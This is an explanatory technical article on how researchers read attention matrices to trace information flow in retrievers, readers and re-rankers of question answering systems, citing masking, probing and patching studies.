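# Using attention matrices to trace information flow in a question answering system

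## Retrievers, readers and the attention matrix

A question answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. An open-domain system receives only the question, so it has to find the answer in a large collection of text such as Wikipedia. Such systems usually have two modules. A retriever selects a small number of passages from the collection, and a reader produces the answer from the question and those passages.

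Both modules are now typically transformers, neural networks that represent each token (a word or a piece of a word) as a vector and pass information between tokens through attention. A transformer computes tables of weights, called attention matrices, which show how strongly each token draws on each other token. Researchers read these matrices to work out which words of the question and the passages led a single run of the system to a particular passage and answer.

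Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* and mentioned, as a side benefit, that attention "could yield more interpretable models". They had looked at the weights of individual heads, the units that compute attention in parallel, and many seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence.

### One question, two modules

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) pairs the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" with a sentence about the actor Sala Baker, best known for "portraying the villain Sauron in the Lord of the Rings trilogy". A keyword search has trouble matching the two because the sentence has "villain" where the question has "bad guy". The paper's system, the Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), compares vectors instead of words.

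The retriever in DPR is a dual encoder. One transformer turns the question into a vector of 768 numbers, a second transformer does the same for the passage, and the relevance score is the inner product of the two vectors (multiply them entry by entry, then add up the results):

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Training raises this score when a question is paired with a passage that answers it and lowers it when the same question is paired with other passages. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the 20 highest-scoring passages contained the answer for 78.4% of the test questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25, the standard keyword method.

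Keeping the two encoders separate saves computation, because a passage's vector does not depend on the question and can be computed in advance. Karpukhin and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words and computed all the vectors in about 8.8 hours on eight GPUs. The finished index then handled 995 questions a second. But the separation makes information harder to trace. The words "bad guy" and "villain" go into different networks, so no attention matrix in the retriever has an entry for that pair.

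The reader does have such entries because it is a cross-encoder, a model that takes the question and one passage as a single sequence, so the tokens of each can attend to the tokens of the other. This allows a finer comparison than an inner product, but the network has to run separately for every pair of question and passage. That makes it impractical for searching 21 million passages, so DPR applies it to at most 100 retrieved ones.

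For each of them the reader computes three probabilities from its final token vectors. As *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (2021) describes the step, a linear layer gives every token a score as the start of the answer and another as its end, while the vector of a special token at the front of the sequence yields a score for the passage as a whole. Softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers with a sum of 1, makes these into probabilities:

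- P_start(s), the probability that the answer begins at token s of the passage
- P_end(t), the probability that it ends at token t
- P_selected(i), the probability that passage i, among all the retrieved ones, is the one to answer from

The score of a span is P_start(s) × P_end(t). The system picks the passage with the highest P_selected and returns the best span in it, so the reader also acts as a re-ranker. Passage selection and span scoring can favor different passages. In an invented example, passage A has a selection probability of 0.6 and a best span score of 0.30, while passage B has 0.4 and 0.81. The system answers from A, although B contains the span with the higher score. Explaining an answer therefore requires explaining both the choice of passage and the choice of span, and different words may account for each.

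Current systems keep the retriever but change most of what comes after it. Dense retrieval still dominates, often combined with keyword search, according to the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026). For re-ranking, many systems now prompt a language model to order the candidates, either a window at a time or in pairs. The reader is by default a generative language model, which takes the question and the retrieved passages in one prompt and writes the answer token by token, so there are no longer start and end probabilities. In what Tang and colleagues call agentic systems, the model also decides during the run whether to search, what query to use and when to stop, so the query that retrieved a passage may include words the model wrote.

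### What one head computes

The unit of all this is the attention head. It receives one vector per token and multiplies each by three learned matrices, which gives every token a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what a token is looking for, the key what it can be found by, and the value what it hands over. If Q, K and V hold these vectors for all tokens, one per row, then the attention matrix is

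A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

and the output of the head is the product AV. Here d is the length of a query or key vector, and softmax works on each row separately.

Entry (i, j) of QKᵀ is the inner product of token i's query and token j's key, and measures how well they match. Dividing by √d keeps these scores in a workable range. Vaswani and colleagues point out that the inner product of two random vectors of length d, with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, has variance d. They suspect that large scores push softmax into a region where the training gradients almost vanish. Their model uses d = 64, so the scores are divided by 8.

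Suppose the input has only three tokens, "bad", "guy" and "villain", and the scaled scores for the query of "guy" are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax computes this row of the attention matrix by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, 11.107.

| Token that "guy" attends to | Score | e^score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| villain | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| bad | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
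| guy (itself) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

The head then computes a new vector for "guy" by adding 0.665 times the value vector of "villain", 0.245 times that of "bad", and 0.090 times that of "guy" itself.

This row shows some properties of the matrix. The matrix is directional. The entry for ("guy", "villain") concerns what "guy" takes in from "villain", while the reverse entry is in another row and can be quite different, because a token's query and key are different vectors. The weights are also relative. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same row, and adding a fourth token with a score of 2 would cut the weight of "villain" from 0.665 to 0.399 without changing its score. Because every row has to sum to 1, a head must distribute its full weight among the tokens even when none of them is useful to it.

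### From one head to a whole network

Each layer of a transformer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, then joins their outputs and projects them back to a single vector per token. DPR's encoders and reader are all copies of BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained to predict words hidden from it in running text. The smaller version, BERT-base, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so each input produces 144 attention matrices. With a 128-token input, each matrix has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries, which makes 2,359,296 attention weights in total. A reader that processes 100 passages of that size to answer one question produces about 236 million.

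The matrices do not contain everything that the network does. In each layer a feed-forward network, two linear maps with a simple non-linear function between them, also transforms the vectors. It treats every position separately, so it can change what a token's vector encodes but cannot move anything from one token to another. Around both the attention step and the feed-forward step runs a residual connection, which adds the input of the step to its output. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, write this out for a generative model of the GPT-2 type as a running sum:

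z(k, l) = z(k, l−1) + a(k, l) + m(k, l)

Layer l adds the output of the attention heads, a, to the vector of token k, then adds the output of the feed-forward network applied to that sum. Only the attention term a draws on other tokens.

The best argument for reading attention matrices is that information has no other route from one token to another inside the network. If "villain" influenced the final vector of "Sauron", the influence passed through entries of these matrices. Tracing that influence is difficult because the term z(k, l−1) in the same equation carries a token's earlier vector forward without attention, and no attention weight measures how large that share is. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "villain" also contains information from its neighbours, so a weight on that position in layer 8 applies to the whole mixture.

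BERT also adds special tokens that are not words, placing [CLS] at the front of every input and [SEP] at the end of each text in it. The retriever uses the final vector of [CLS] to represent the whole question or passage, and the reader uses its own final [CLS] vector to score passages for selection. *What Does BERT Look At? (2019)*, an early study of BERT's attention heads, reports that these special tokens play an important role in the model's attention.

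The reader's input consists of [CLS], the question, [SEP], the passage and [SEP], and DPR adds another [SEP] between the passage's title and its text. Each attention matrix therefore has question-to-question, question-to-passage, passage-to-question and passage-to-passage blocks, plus the rows and columns of the special tokens. Devlin and colleagues note that joining two texts in this way amounts to cross-attention in both directions. With 12 question tokens, 112 passage tokens and 4 special tokens, the two blocks that connect the question and passage hold only 2 × 12 × 112 = 2,688 of the 16,384 entries, or about 16%.

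In a generative model, by contrast, every entry above the diagonal of the attention matrix is 0. The model predicts each token from those before it, so during training it must not have access to the tokens it is supposed to predict. A causal mask blocks that access by setting the score of every link from a token to a later one to minus infinity before the softmax. Since e to the power of minus infinity is 0, the resulting weight is 0. For 128 tokens, the mask zeroes 8,128 of the 16,384 entries, just under half. The first token can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1 in every head.

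The mask makes the order of the prompt matter. In one of the tasks that Variengien and Winsor built, a story set in Valencia comes first and a question about the name of the city follows. The story tokens can't attend to the question, so the model has to encode the story without any information about the question, and every link between the two runs from the question, or from the start of the answer, back to the story. In another version of the task, the question comes first and the links run from the story back to the question. Each token the model generates adds a row to every matrix, so anyone reading the matrices for a long answer has to decide which rows count as "the answer".

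### What a weight is supposed to represent

In 2023, Shao, Sun and colleagues presented VEQA, a visual tool for inspecting systems like DPR, in *Visual Explanation for Open-domain Question Answering with BERT*. This line of work depends on their claim that the attention matrix entry for tokens i and j represents an interaction between the two "to some extent". They write that one can use the matrix and its variants to analyse the flow of information within the modules.

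The claim qualified by "to some extent" is partly true by definition, since the weight is exactly the factor by which the head scales the value vector of token j before adding it to the output for token i. Whether a large weight means that token j mattered for the answer depends on other things too, including the value vector being scaled. Sun (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes explanations that give one importance score per token from those that give a score for each pair of tokens. An attention matrix also has one number per pair, but Sun defines a pair's score as its estimated contribution to the model's prediction, and the attention formula does not include the prediction. For example, DPR's reader selects the passage and extracts the span in a single run of one network, so the same 144 matrices would have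 to explain both predictions.

The usual terms for this problem come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. A picture with a thick line from "bad guy" to "villain" is highly plausible, because a person would find the answer that way. But a reader model could in principle reach "Sauron" by matching "Lord of the Rings" and taking the nearest character name. The picture would then be just as convincing, even though it misrepresented how the model found the answer.

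An explanation can also help people make better decisions without reflecting how the model reasoned. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though the highlights reflect nothing of how the model decided. For the same reason, they argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People can judge whether an explanation looks right, but not whether it matches the model's reasoning, because if they already knew that reasoning they would not need an explanation.

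They propose to treat any heat map, including an attention map, as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, and to test that claim. The common test, erasure, deletes the words the map ranks highest and checks whether the decision changes. Sun notes that a deletion can remove context the model needed or leave a text unlike anything it was trained on, and that different tests can give different results for the same method. Every test is a proxy because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, and Sun still considers validating faithfulness an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no method to pass in all cases and asked for faithfulness to be graded by degree instead of judged yes or no. In their example, a method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but fail on a question answering task.

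## Reading raw attention inside a reader

The simplest way to read a reader's attention matrix is to split it into four blocks (question to question, question to passage, passage to question, and passage to passage) and compare these across layers and heads. Researchers often omit the rows and columns of special tokens from their plots, because the large weights there would make the other weights hard to see.

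A block's name gives the direction of attention, but information moves the other way. In the passage-to-question block, passage tokens attend to the question, so information about the question enters the passage vectors. This is easy to get backwards when reading a heat map.

A comparison must also account for block size. In an input with 12 question tokens, 112 passage tokens and 4 special tokens, a passage token that spread its attention evenly would give 9.4% to the question and 87.5% to the passage. A head whose passage tokens give 30% to the question is therefore strongly directed at the question, even though the passage may still receive more in total.

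### Masking one block at a time

The weights alone do not show how much a reader depends on a block. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Multilingual multi-aspect explainability analyses on machine reading comprehension models* by masking blocks. They used BERT-base readers for SQuAD, which has over 100,000 English questions, and CMRC 2018, which has about 10,000 Chinese ones. In both datasets, the answer is a span of the passage. To mask a block, they set its scores to −10,000 before the softmax, which makes its weights nearly 0 and the remaining weights in each row sum to about 1.

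In one series of experiments, they trained the reader on the task with the mask in place, so the network could adapt to it. In the other, they trained the reader without a mask and then masked a block in all layers. The table gives the exact-match score, the percentage of questions for which the reader returned exactly the reference answer, averaged over five training runs.

| Masked block | SQuAD, masked in training | SQuAD, masked afterwards | CMRC, masked in training | CMRC, masked afterwards |
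|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80.7 | 80.7 | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| question to question | 76.4 | 40.5 | 60.1 | 27.1 |
| question to passage | 79.9 | 77.5 | 64.5 | 56.4 |
| passage to question | 12.8 | 4.4 | 15.1 | 1.6 |
| passage to passage | 34.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 | 28.6 |

Both languages give the same broad result. The reader can't do without passage-to-question and passage-to-passage attention, and it hardly misses question-to-passage attention.

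Cui and colleagues attribute the gap between the two cross-text blocks to length. A passage has many more tokens than a question, so masking passage-to-question attention stops far more tokens from attending to the other text. A more direct reason is that such readers compute the start and end scores from the final vectors of the passage tokens. If those tokens can never attend to the question, at best a trace of it reaches them through the special tokens, and the reader has to select an answer with little or no information about the question. The question tokens' final vectors do not enter the span scores, so it matters much less whether they contain information from the passage.

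A natural way to draw an attention map is to start from a question word and show which passage words it attends to. This map comes from the question-to-passage block. Removing that block lowers an English reader's score by 0.7 points if the reader can adapt to the change and by 3.2 points if it can't.

The two series also measure different things. A SQuAD reader trained without question-to-question attention can still score 76.4, so the block is not strictly necessary, but removing it from a reader already trained with it lowers the score to 40.5. Some of that drop reflects real reliance on the block, and some probably occurs because the later layers receive vectors unlike any they received in training, a problem that also affects erasure tests on words. The one exception to the pattern in the table is that a Chinese-language reader trained without passage-to-passage attention does worse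 than one that has it removed after training.

### Do larger weights matter more?

To test individual weights rather than whole blocks, Cui and colleagues removed only the ten largest weights of a block from the trained reader. In the passage-to-question block, this lowered the SQuAD score from 80.7 to 45.8. In the passage-to-passage block, the score was still 78.4, although removing that whole block ruins performance. The information that passage tokens pass to each other is apparently spread over many modest weights, so a plot showing only the strongest weights would miss it.

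They then masked one rank of attention weight at a time, from the largest to the tenth largest, and correlated the reader's score with the rank. If larger weights matter more, masking rank 1 should lower the score most, and the correlation should be clearly positive. It was clearly positive for passage-to-question attention, at 0.77 on SQuAD (English) and 0.78 on CMRC (Chinese). For question-to-passage attention, it was 0.16 and 0.13, with standard deviations of 0.44 and 0.53 over the five runs, so there was no reliable relation. For passage-to-passage attention, it was 0.53 and 0.29, the second with a standard deviation of 0.30. For question-to-question attention, it was 0.62 and −0.32.

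Cui and colleagues conclude that attention is a "conditional explanation" whose weights track importance in two blocks, passage-to-question and passage-to-passage. Their results firmly support this relationship only for passage-to-question attention.

BERT's heads put a great deal of attention on the special tokens and on the diagonal, where each token attends to itself, but these weights turned out to be among the least needed. Readers trained with the diagonal masked scored 80.6 on SQuAD and 64.5 on CMRC, no worse than normal. Masking any single special token made almost no difference, but masking all three lowered the SQuAD score by 1.7 points.

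### Layers, models and single heads

Cui and colleagues also masked one block in one layer at a time. Masking passage-to-passage attention hurt performance from the first layer on, but masking in the twelfth and last layer had almost no effect. When they masked by head number instead, the English and Chinese readers showed no common pattern beyond their dependence on the same two blocks.

In these single-layer tests, removing passage-to-passage attention did more damage than removing passage-to-question attention. Removing each block from every layer produced the opposite order on SQuAD. The difference is likely because question information can enter the passage vectors in any of twelve layers, so it can still enter through the other eleven when passage-to-question attention is removed from one.

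The ranking held up fairly well in other models. In ELECTRA, which learned to spot replaced words instead of predicting hidden ones, passage-to-passage attention again ranked first and passage-to-question attention second. In ALBERT, which uses the same parameters in every layer, the passage-to-passage block still ranked first, but the other three were about equal. Masking any single block hurt the large versions of all three models less. In a few layers of ELECTRA, masking all attention did less harm than masking one block, so the combined effect is not just the sum of the separate effects.

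The paper has weaker evidence that harder questions need more question-to-question attention. The evidence comes partly from the "why" questions in SQuAD, but the test had only 158 of them, so each one moves the score by 0.6 points. It also comes from a set of difficult Chinese questions that are longer than the ordinary ones, and length alone might explain the effect.

Cui and colleagues gave their SQuAD reader a one-sentence passage, in which a red book lies on a desk and a green pen on a chair, and asked where the pen was. Head 12 showed an all-to-question pattern in layer 11, with nearly every token attending to the question, but an identity pattern in layer 12, with most tokens attending to themselves. They concluded that one cannot follow a fixed set of heads through the layers. That is right, because each layer has its own learned matrices and "head 12" is only a position in a list.

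Cui and colleagues then selected four heads in each of the two layers by hand. In the selected layer 12 heads, the question word "where" attended to both "on the desk" and "on the chair", while "on the chair" attended back to "where". They infer that the reader combined the two directions to choose "on the chair". This explanation is plausible and fits the block results, since only the passage-to-question direction singles out the right phrase. But it relies on 8 of 24 heads selected for the patterns they showed, and on a layer whose attention the reader barely needs, according to the masking tests. They note that a similar pattern already appeared in layer 11.

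### Evidence that does not use attention

Two studies looked at the same kind of reader with other instruments, which gives a check on the block analysis.

van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, ignored the weights and examined the token vectors between layers. They projected the vectors onto two dimensions and looked at which tokens lay close together. They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to extract specific information from each layer's vectors, such as whether two mentions refer to the same thing or whether a sentence contains the facts needed for the answer. Their readers were BERT models trained on SQuAD, on HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several places) and on bAbI (artificial puzzles).

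They describe four phases, illustrated by the question "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?", to which the answer is "detention":

1. In early layers tokens group by topic, with school words in one cluster and countries in another.
2. In middle layers they group by their relations in this particular text, so that "detention", "schools" and the countries that use it come together.
3. Later, the question tokens move next to the tokens of the sentence that holds the answer.
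4. In the last layers most clusters dissolve and "detention" stands apart from everything else.

The phases overlap, and the pictures should be read with some caution because Van Aken and colleagues tried three projection methods and kept the one with the most distinct clusters. They checked the clusters in the full space with a second algorithm, but chose the number of clusters by looking at the projection. The probes are firmer evidence. On SQuAD and bAbI, they identified the relevant sentences better in higher layers. However, a probe only shows that the information is present in the vectors, not whether the reader uses it.

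Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, asked instead which passage words influence the answer from each layer onwards. Their method, integrated gradients, moves a word's vector from zero to its actual value in 50 steps, averages how strongly the answer's probability responds, and converts the result into an importance score. They then sorted the five highest-scoring passage words in each layer by type. On SQuAD, words that also occur in the question made up 22.9% of the top five in the first layer and 12.0% in the last. The share of words in the answer span rose from 27.0% to 34.6%, and the share of words around the answer rose from 9.5% to 13.7%. On DuoRC, a set of questions about longer texts, the share of words that also occur in the question fell from 17.9% to 6.0%, but the share of words around the answer fluctuated without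 a clear trend.

Both studies find that the answer words stand apart from the rest of the passage in the last layers. The masking tests did not look for this separation, but the heavy losses from masking passage-to-passage attention fit the second phase that van Aken and colleagues describe, because passage words can only group by their relations in the text if they attend to each other. The separation need not conflict with Cui and colleagues' finding that a reader can lose its final layer of attention. By then the passage vectors may already contain what they need from the question, and the last feed-forward network, whose effect does not appear in any attention matrix, can push the answer tokens away from the rest.

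Ramnath and colleagues place the interaction between question and passage in the first layers, while van Aken and colleagues place it in the later ones. They may be describing different events, although neither study tested this. A passage word that repeats a question word can be important long before the network has identified the relevant sentence.

One result from Ramnath and colleagues doesn't fit a neat sequence of layer roles. For questions asking "how many" or "how much", the share of the passage's numbers that ranked among the top five words by importance rose from 5.6% in the first layer to 15.5% in the last. Asked how many Super Bowl appearances the Broncos had made, the reader gave high importance in its late layers to "eight", "four" and "second", but still answered "eight". The reader would look confused on an importance map of its late layers, yet it got 87.35% of such SQuAD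 questions exactly right.

### What the viewers display

Most people first see attention matrices in a viewer. BertViz, which Cui and colleagues used for their pictures, shows the input twice, side by side, and draws a line from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right, with darker lines for larger weights. An identity pattern appears as parallel horizontal lines, and an all-to-question pattern appears as lines that converge on one corner. The viewer shows the weights faithfully, but the user has to choose which of the 144 matrices to look at.

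*Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) presents a viewer that shows all layers at once. It places the last layer's [CLS] token in the centre, because the models it displays classify sentence pairs from that token's vector. The first ring around it contains the tokens that [CLS] attends to above a threshold in at least one head, the next ring contains the tokens that those attend to, and so on out to the first layer. Twelve small marks next to each word represent the twelve heads. The viewer can also overlay two models, usually BERT before and after fine-tuning, and colours each mark by the model in which that head is active.

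DeRose and colleagues' question answering example is a verification task, in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. The question is "What percentage of this farmland grows wheat?" and the sentence is "More than 50% of this area grows wheat." When a user selects "more than 50%", the viewer highlights "what" in the layer before and the rest of the question further back. In a second example, the user selects "what year" and finds that "1950s" depends on it in the next layer. A model not trained for the task mostly lacks these connections. In many pairs where the sentence does answer the question, DeRose and colleagues saw the same pattern, with the question word connecting the rest of the question to the answer span. Because the task doesn't require the model to locate that span, they take this as a sign that training taught it something relevant rather than just an accidental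 cue.

The evidence is a set of examples. DeRose and colleagues did not test whether masking the bridge changed the verdict, and their user feedback, from three language researchers and seven crowdsourced recruits, was about how usable and informative the display was. The threshold also matters because it drops small weights, and in the passage-to-passage block of Cui's readers, the small weights together accounted for most of the effect.

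### From blocks to spans in current readers

A generative reader has a long prompt with many documents, so four blocks are too coarse. The usual step is to cut the prompt into spans (the instruction, the question and each document) and ask how much attention the answer gives to each. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, take the matrix row from which the model generates the first token of its answer and compute, for layer l and span σ,

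M(l, σ) = (1 / (H · |σ|)) · Σ_h Σ_{i∈σ} a(l, h, i)

Here a(l, h, i) is the weight on prompt token i in head h, H is the number of heads and |σ| is the number of tokens in the span. The formula sums the span's weight over all heads, then divides by the number of heads and by the span's length. Dividing by length changes the ranking. If a 100-token document receives 0.20 of a row's weight and a 10-token question receives 0.05, the document has four times the total weight but less than half the weight per token (0.002 against 0.005).

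Finally, they keep only the documents' values and rescale them to sum to 1 in each layer. This removes attention to the instruction and to the opening tokens of the prompt, which often act as attention sinks.

Zhang and colleagues studied why models fail on multi-hop questions, which need two facts from different places. One example asks which county the racing driver Lloyd Dane was born in. One document gives the town, Eldon in Missouri, and another puts Eldon in Miller County. Each prompt held the two needed documents and 16 distractors, split into beginning, middle and tail buckets of six documents each. The needed documents were in the same bucket at varying distances in one test, and in different buckets in the other. They ran five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,246 questions from MuSiQue, a set built on Wikipedia, and 402 from NeoQA, which uses invented news so that a model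 can't answer from memory.

Accuracy depended on which bucket the two documents were in, and hardly at all on the distance between them. On MuSiQue, scores differed by 8.31 points on average between buckets and by 1.87 within one. When the documents were split between buckets, accuracy fell towards that of the worse bucket, which Zhang and colleagues call the weakest link effect. Ministral-8B answered 29.71% correctly with both documents at the beginning, 18.67% with both in the middle, and 21.54% with one in each, which is below the 24.19% average of the first two.

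They then added a sentence to the prompt naming the two documents that held the answer. On MuSiQue, this raised accuracy in the tail bucket by 4.83 to 11.49 points. They take this as evidence that the models had failed to notice the facts but could combine them once pointed to them. As they acknowledge, the hint also shrinks the search from 18 documents to 2, so the gain is an upper bound on the effect of noticing alone.

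Zhang and colleagues attribute this gain to attention. They measured how much attention Qwen2.5-7B gave each document with and without the hint, over 100 questions, with the two needed documents placed first and second. The needed documents' share rose with the hint, mainly in the deep layers, and they say this confirms that a lack of attention was the bottleneck. The comparison is too weak to confirm that. They filled the sample first with questions the model answered correctly only with the hint, then with questions it answered correctly both times, and excluded those where the hint did harm. The hint also changed both attention and accuracy, so both could have risen without one causing the other. Testing the explanation would require changing the attention without changing the prompt's wording.

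Readers that also take in an image show how easily such averages mislead. *When RAG Hurts* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about a picture with the help of retrieved text. Adding the text, even when it was relevant, made the models get some questions wrong that they had answered correctly without it. It also reduced the total attention on image tokens in the last layer, averaged over heads, by 12.1% to 41.1%, depending on the model. Some reduction is expected whether or not the model is neglecting the picture, because each row of the attention matrix sums to 1 and any weight on the hundreds of new tokens leaves less for the others.

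Their other observations are better evidence. Within the image, attention moved from the regions the question was about to the background, a shift that the fixed row sum does not require. A remedy that repeats the question after the retrieved text and mixes in the attention output of the question's first copy raised accuracy by up to 4.76, 9.20 and 6.18 points on three benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues report that an earlier method, ALFAR, is based on the opposite diagnosis, that such models attend too much to the image and too little to the text, and shifts attention toward the text.

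### What an average over heads hides

Suppose a layer has four heads. In one case, each head gives the needed document 0.25 of its attention. In another, one head gives it 0.97 and the other three give it 0.01 each. The average is 0.25 in both cases, but only the second has a head that specialises in that document, and removing that head might change the answer. Current language models contain such heads, called retrieval heads. The average can also stay the same when one head's attention rises and another's falls by the same amount, and it weights all heads equally although their value vectors differ in size and content.

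Zhang and colleagues also break the results down by head, and report that the shift towards the needed documents is uniform across heads. But they average each head number over 26 layers, so head 5 in their chart is the mean of 26 separately trained heads that happen to be fifth in their layers. This is the mistake illustrated by the pen example. Such averages would look much alike even if only a handful of heads produced the whole shift.

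Rescaling also hides how much of a row's attention the documents receive in total. If they receive only 2%, a document whose share of that doubles from 5% to 10% has gained one thousandth of the row's attention. In the chart, the layer looks just as affected as one where the documents receive most of the attention.

One widely used measure avoids the averaging by keeping every head separate. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, wanted to detect answers that the supplied text does not support. For each head, at each generated token, they compute the lookback ratio:

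lookback ratio = A_context / (A_context + A_new)

A_context is the average attention weight per prompt token, and A_new is the average per token of the answer so far. If 1,000 prompt tokens receive 0.8 of the weight in a row and 20 answer tokens receive 0.2, the averages are 0.0008 and 0.01, and the ratio A_context / (A_context + A_new) is 0.07. A low ratio alone doesn't show that the text is unsupported, because the ratio also depends on the lengths of the prompt and answer and on what is normal for that head. A linear classifier takes the ratios of all heads in all layers, averaged over a stretch of the answer, and learns from labelled examples which heads' ratios separate supported from unsupported text. It did about as well as detectors that use the model's full hidden states, and a classifier trained on a 7-billion-parameter model also worked on a 13-billion-parameter one.

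The ratio treats the whole prompt as a single span. A reader may attend to the prompt just as much when it copies an answer from the wrong document as when it answers correctly, so the ratio can flag a reader that is relying less on its sources but can't identify which source it used.

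## What attention can show about a retriever

DPR's retriever encodes the question and the passage in separate runs, so its attention matrices contain no links between them. For a question of 10 tokens and a passage of 120, not counting special tokens, each head of the question encoder computes a 10 × 10 matrix, and each head of the passage encoder computes a 120 × 120 matrix. One matrix of each kind gives 14,500 entries in total. A cross-encoder encodes the question and passage together, so each head computes one 130 × 130 matrix with 16,900 entries. The extra 2,400 entries link the question and the passage, with 1,200 in each direction.

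No processing of the retriever's matrices can recover these links, because averaging over heads or multiplying matrices across layers only combines links within one text.

### What the dual encoder's matrices do show

The attention matrices show how the encoder compresses each text into a vector. DPR represents a text by its final [CLS] vector, so in the last layer only the [CLS] row of each matrix can affect the score.

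DPR encodes each passage before it receives a question, so a passage's attention matrices are the same for every question. Heavy attention on "villain" in the passage about Sala Baker therefore cannot be a response to "bad guy" in a question. At most, it suggests that the word strongly influences the passage vector. The effect of that influence on a match depends on the question vector.

Suppose vectors had three entries instead of 768, and the passage vector was (1, 5, 3). A question with the vector (2, 0, 1) scores 2 × 1 + 0 × 5 + 1 × 3 = 5. A question with the vector (0, 1, 0) also scores 5. The passage, its attention matrices and the score are the same in both cases, but the first question's score comes only from the outer entries and the second's only from the middle one.

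An explanation of the match therefore has to start from the score. One can delete a passage word, encode the passage again and measure how far the inner product falls. One can also use derivatives. If a is an attention weight inside the passage encoder, then

∂sim(q, p)/∂a = E_Q(q) · ∂E_P(p)/∂a

The first factor depends on the question, while the second depends only on the passage. Increasing the same weight can therefore raise the score for one question and lower it for another. For example, DPR relies on passage titles, but heavy attention to a title in the passage encoder would not be enough to show this.

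*MechIR* (2025) presents a framework for testing retrieval models by activation patching. This means running a model on two versions of a text, copying one component's output from one run into the other, and measuring the effect. The demonstration added question terms to passages from two public test collections. In a dual encoder, the effect was spread out and no single head responded strongly, while in a cross-encoder several heads responded consistently.

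This contrast is expected given the architecture. A head in the passage encoder can respond to a rare or repeated word, but it has no information about whether that word is in the question.

### Inside a re-ranker

A cross-encoder used as a re-ranker has the missing links, and it produces a single number per passage, so researchers can measure how much each head changes that number. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, did this for a version of MiniLM, a small 12-layer relative of BERT, trained on the search dataset MS MARCO. They wanted to know whether its computation resembles BM25, which scores a passage by

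Σ_t IDF(t) · f(t) · (k + 1) / (f(t) + k · (1 − b + b · length/average length))

Here f(t) is how often question term t occurs in the passage, and IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is higher for rarer words. The constant k makes each further repetition count less, and b sets the penalty for long passages.

Lu and colleagues compared pairs of passages, such as "Quebec is a small city in Canada" and the same sentence with "Quebec" added at the end. In other pairs, they added a similar word instead, such as "Toronto". They used path patching, a stricter form of activation patching that copies one head's output between runs and lets only one chosen later component respond to it. This let them work backwards from the score to trace which heads passed on the effect of the added word.

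Lu and colleagues found 13 "matching heads" in layers 0 to 8. In these heads, tokens attend strongly to copies of themselves and mildly to words of similar meaning. Two heads in layers 8 and 9 then spread this information about rarer question words among all the question tokens. Four heads in layer 10 move it from the question tokens to the [CLS] token, which the model uses to compute its score. One of these four heads attends mainly to the rarest question word, and another attends mainly to common ones. The model stores something close to IDF in its table of initial token vectors. When Lu and colleagues edited a word's value there, the scores of passages containing that word mostly changed as predicted.

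Replacing the matching heads' output with its average lowered the mean score of passages with an added question word from 5.15 to −4.39. The effect is large, but it would be easier to judge next to the same ablation of 13 other heads.

As a further check, they tried to predict the model's scores with a linear formula. The formula used each question token's total attention to the passage in the 13 heads and its stored IDF value. For short questions, the predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.82, compared with 0.42 for BM25. Across 12 other datasets, the median correlation was 0.84.

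The formula was worse at ranking. On NDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant passages near the top, it averaged 0.451, or 88% of the cross-encoder's 0.510. But the same regression with random inputs reached 0.350, or 69%, because every method only reordered ten passages that BM25 had already selected. BM25's own order scored 0.527, higher than the cross-encoder's.

More attention does not always mean more relevance. When Lu and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to a passage, attention from question tokens to passage tokens in the matching heads generally rose, while the model's relevance score fell. They conclude that these attention weights reflect repetition and length as well as matching, and that the model has learned to separate them later.

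### Where the relevance information goes

Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (*How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, 2026) studied the same MiniLM model and two larger re-rankers, MonoBERT-base and MonoBERT-large. They divided each attention matrix into 25 blocks, one for every pair among [CLS], question, first [SEP], passage and second [SEP]. One of their methods learns a mask that removes as much attention as possible while preserving the predictions. The mask lowered MiniLM's NDCG@10 from 0.74 to 0.71 on one test collection, and no change on any collection was statistically significant.

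What the masks kept, together with a gradient-based measure of importance, suggests three stages:

1. From the early to the middle layers, question and passage tokens attend to their own text and to each other.
2. In later layers, information accumulates in the question tokens.
3. In the last few layers it moves to [CLS], mostly from the question tokens in MiniLM and from both texts in the MonoBERT models.

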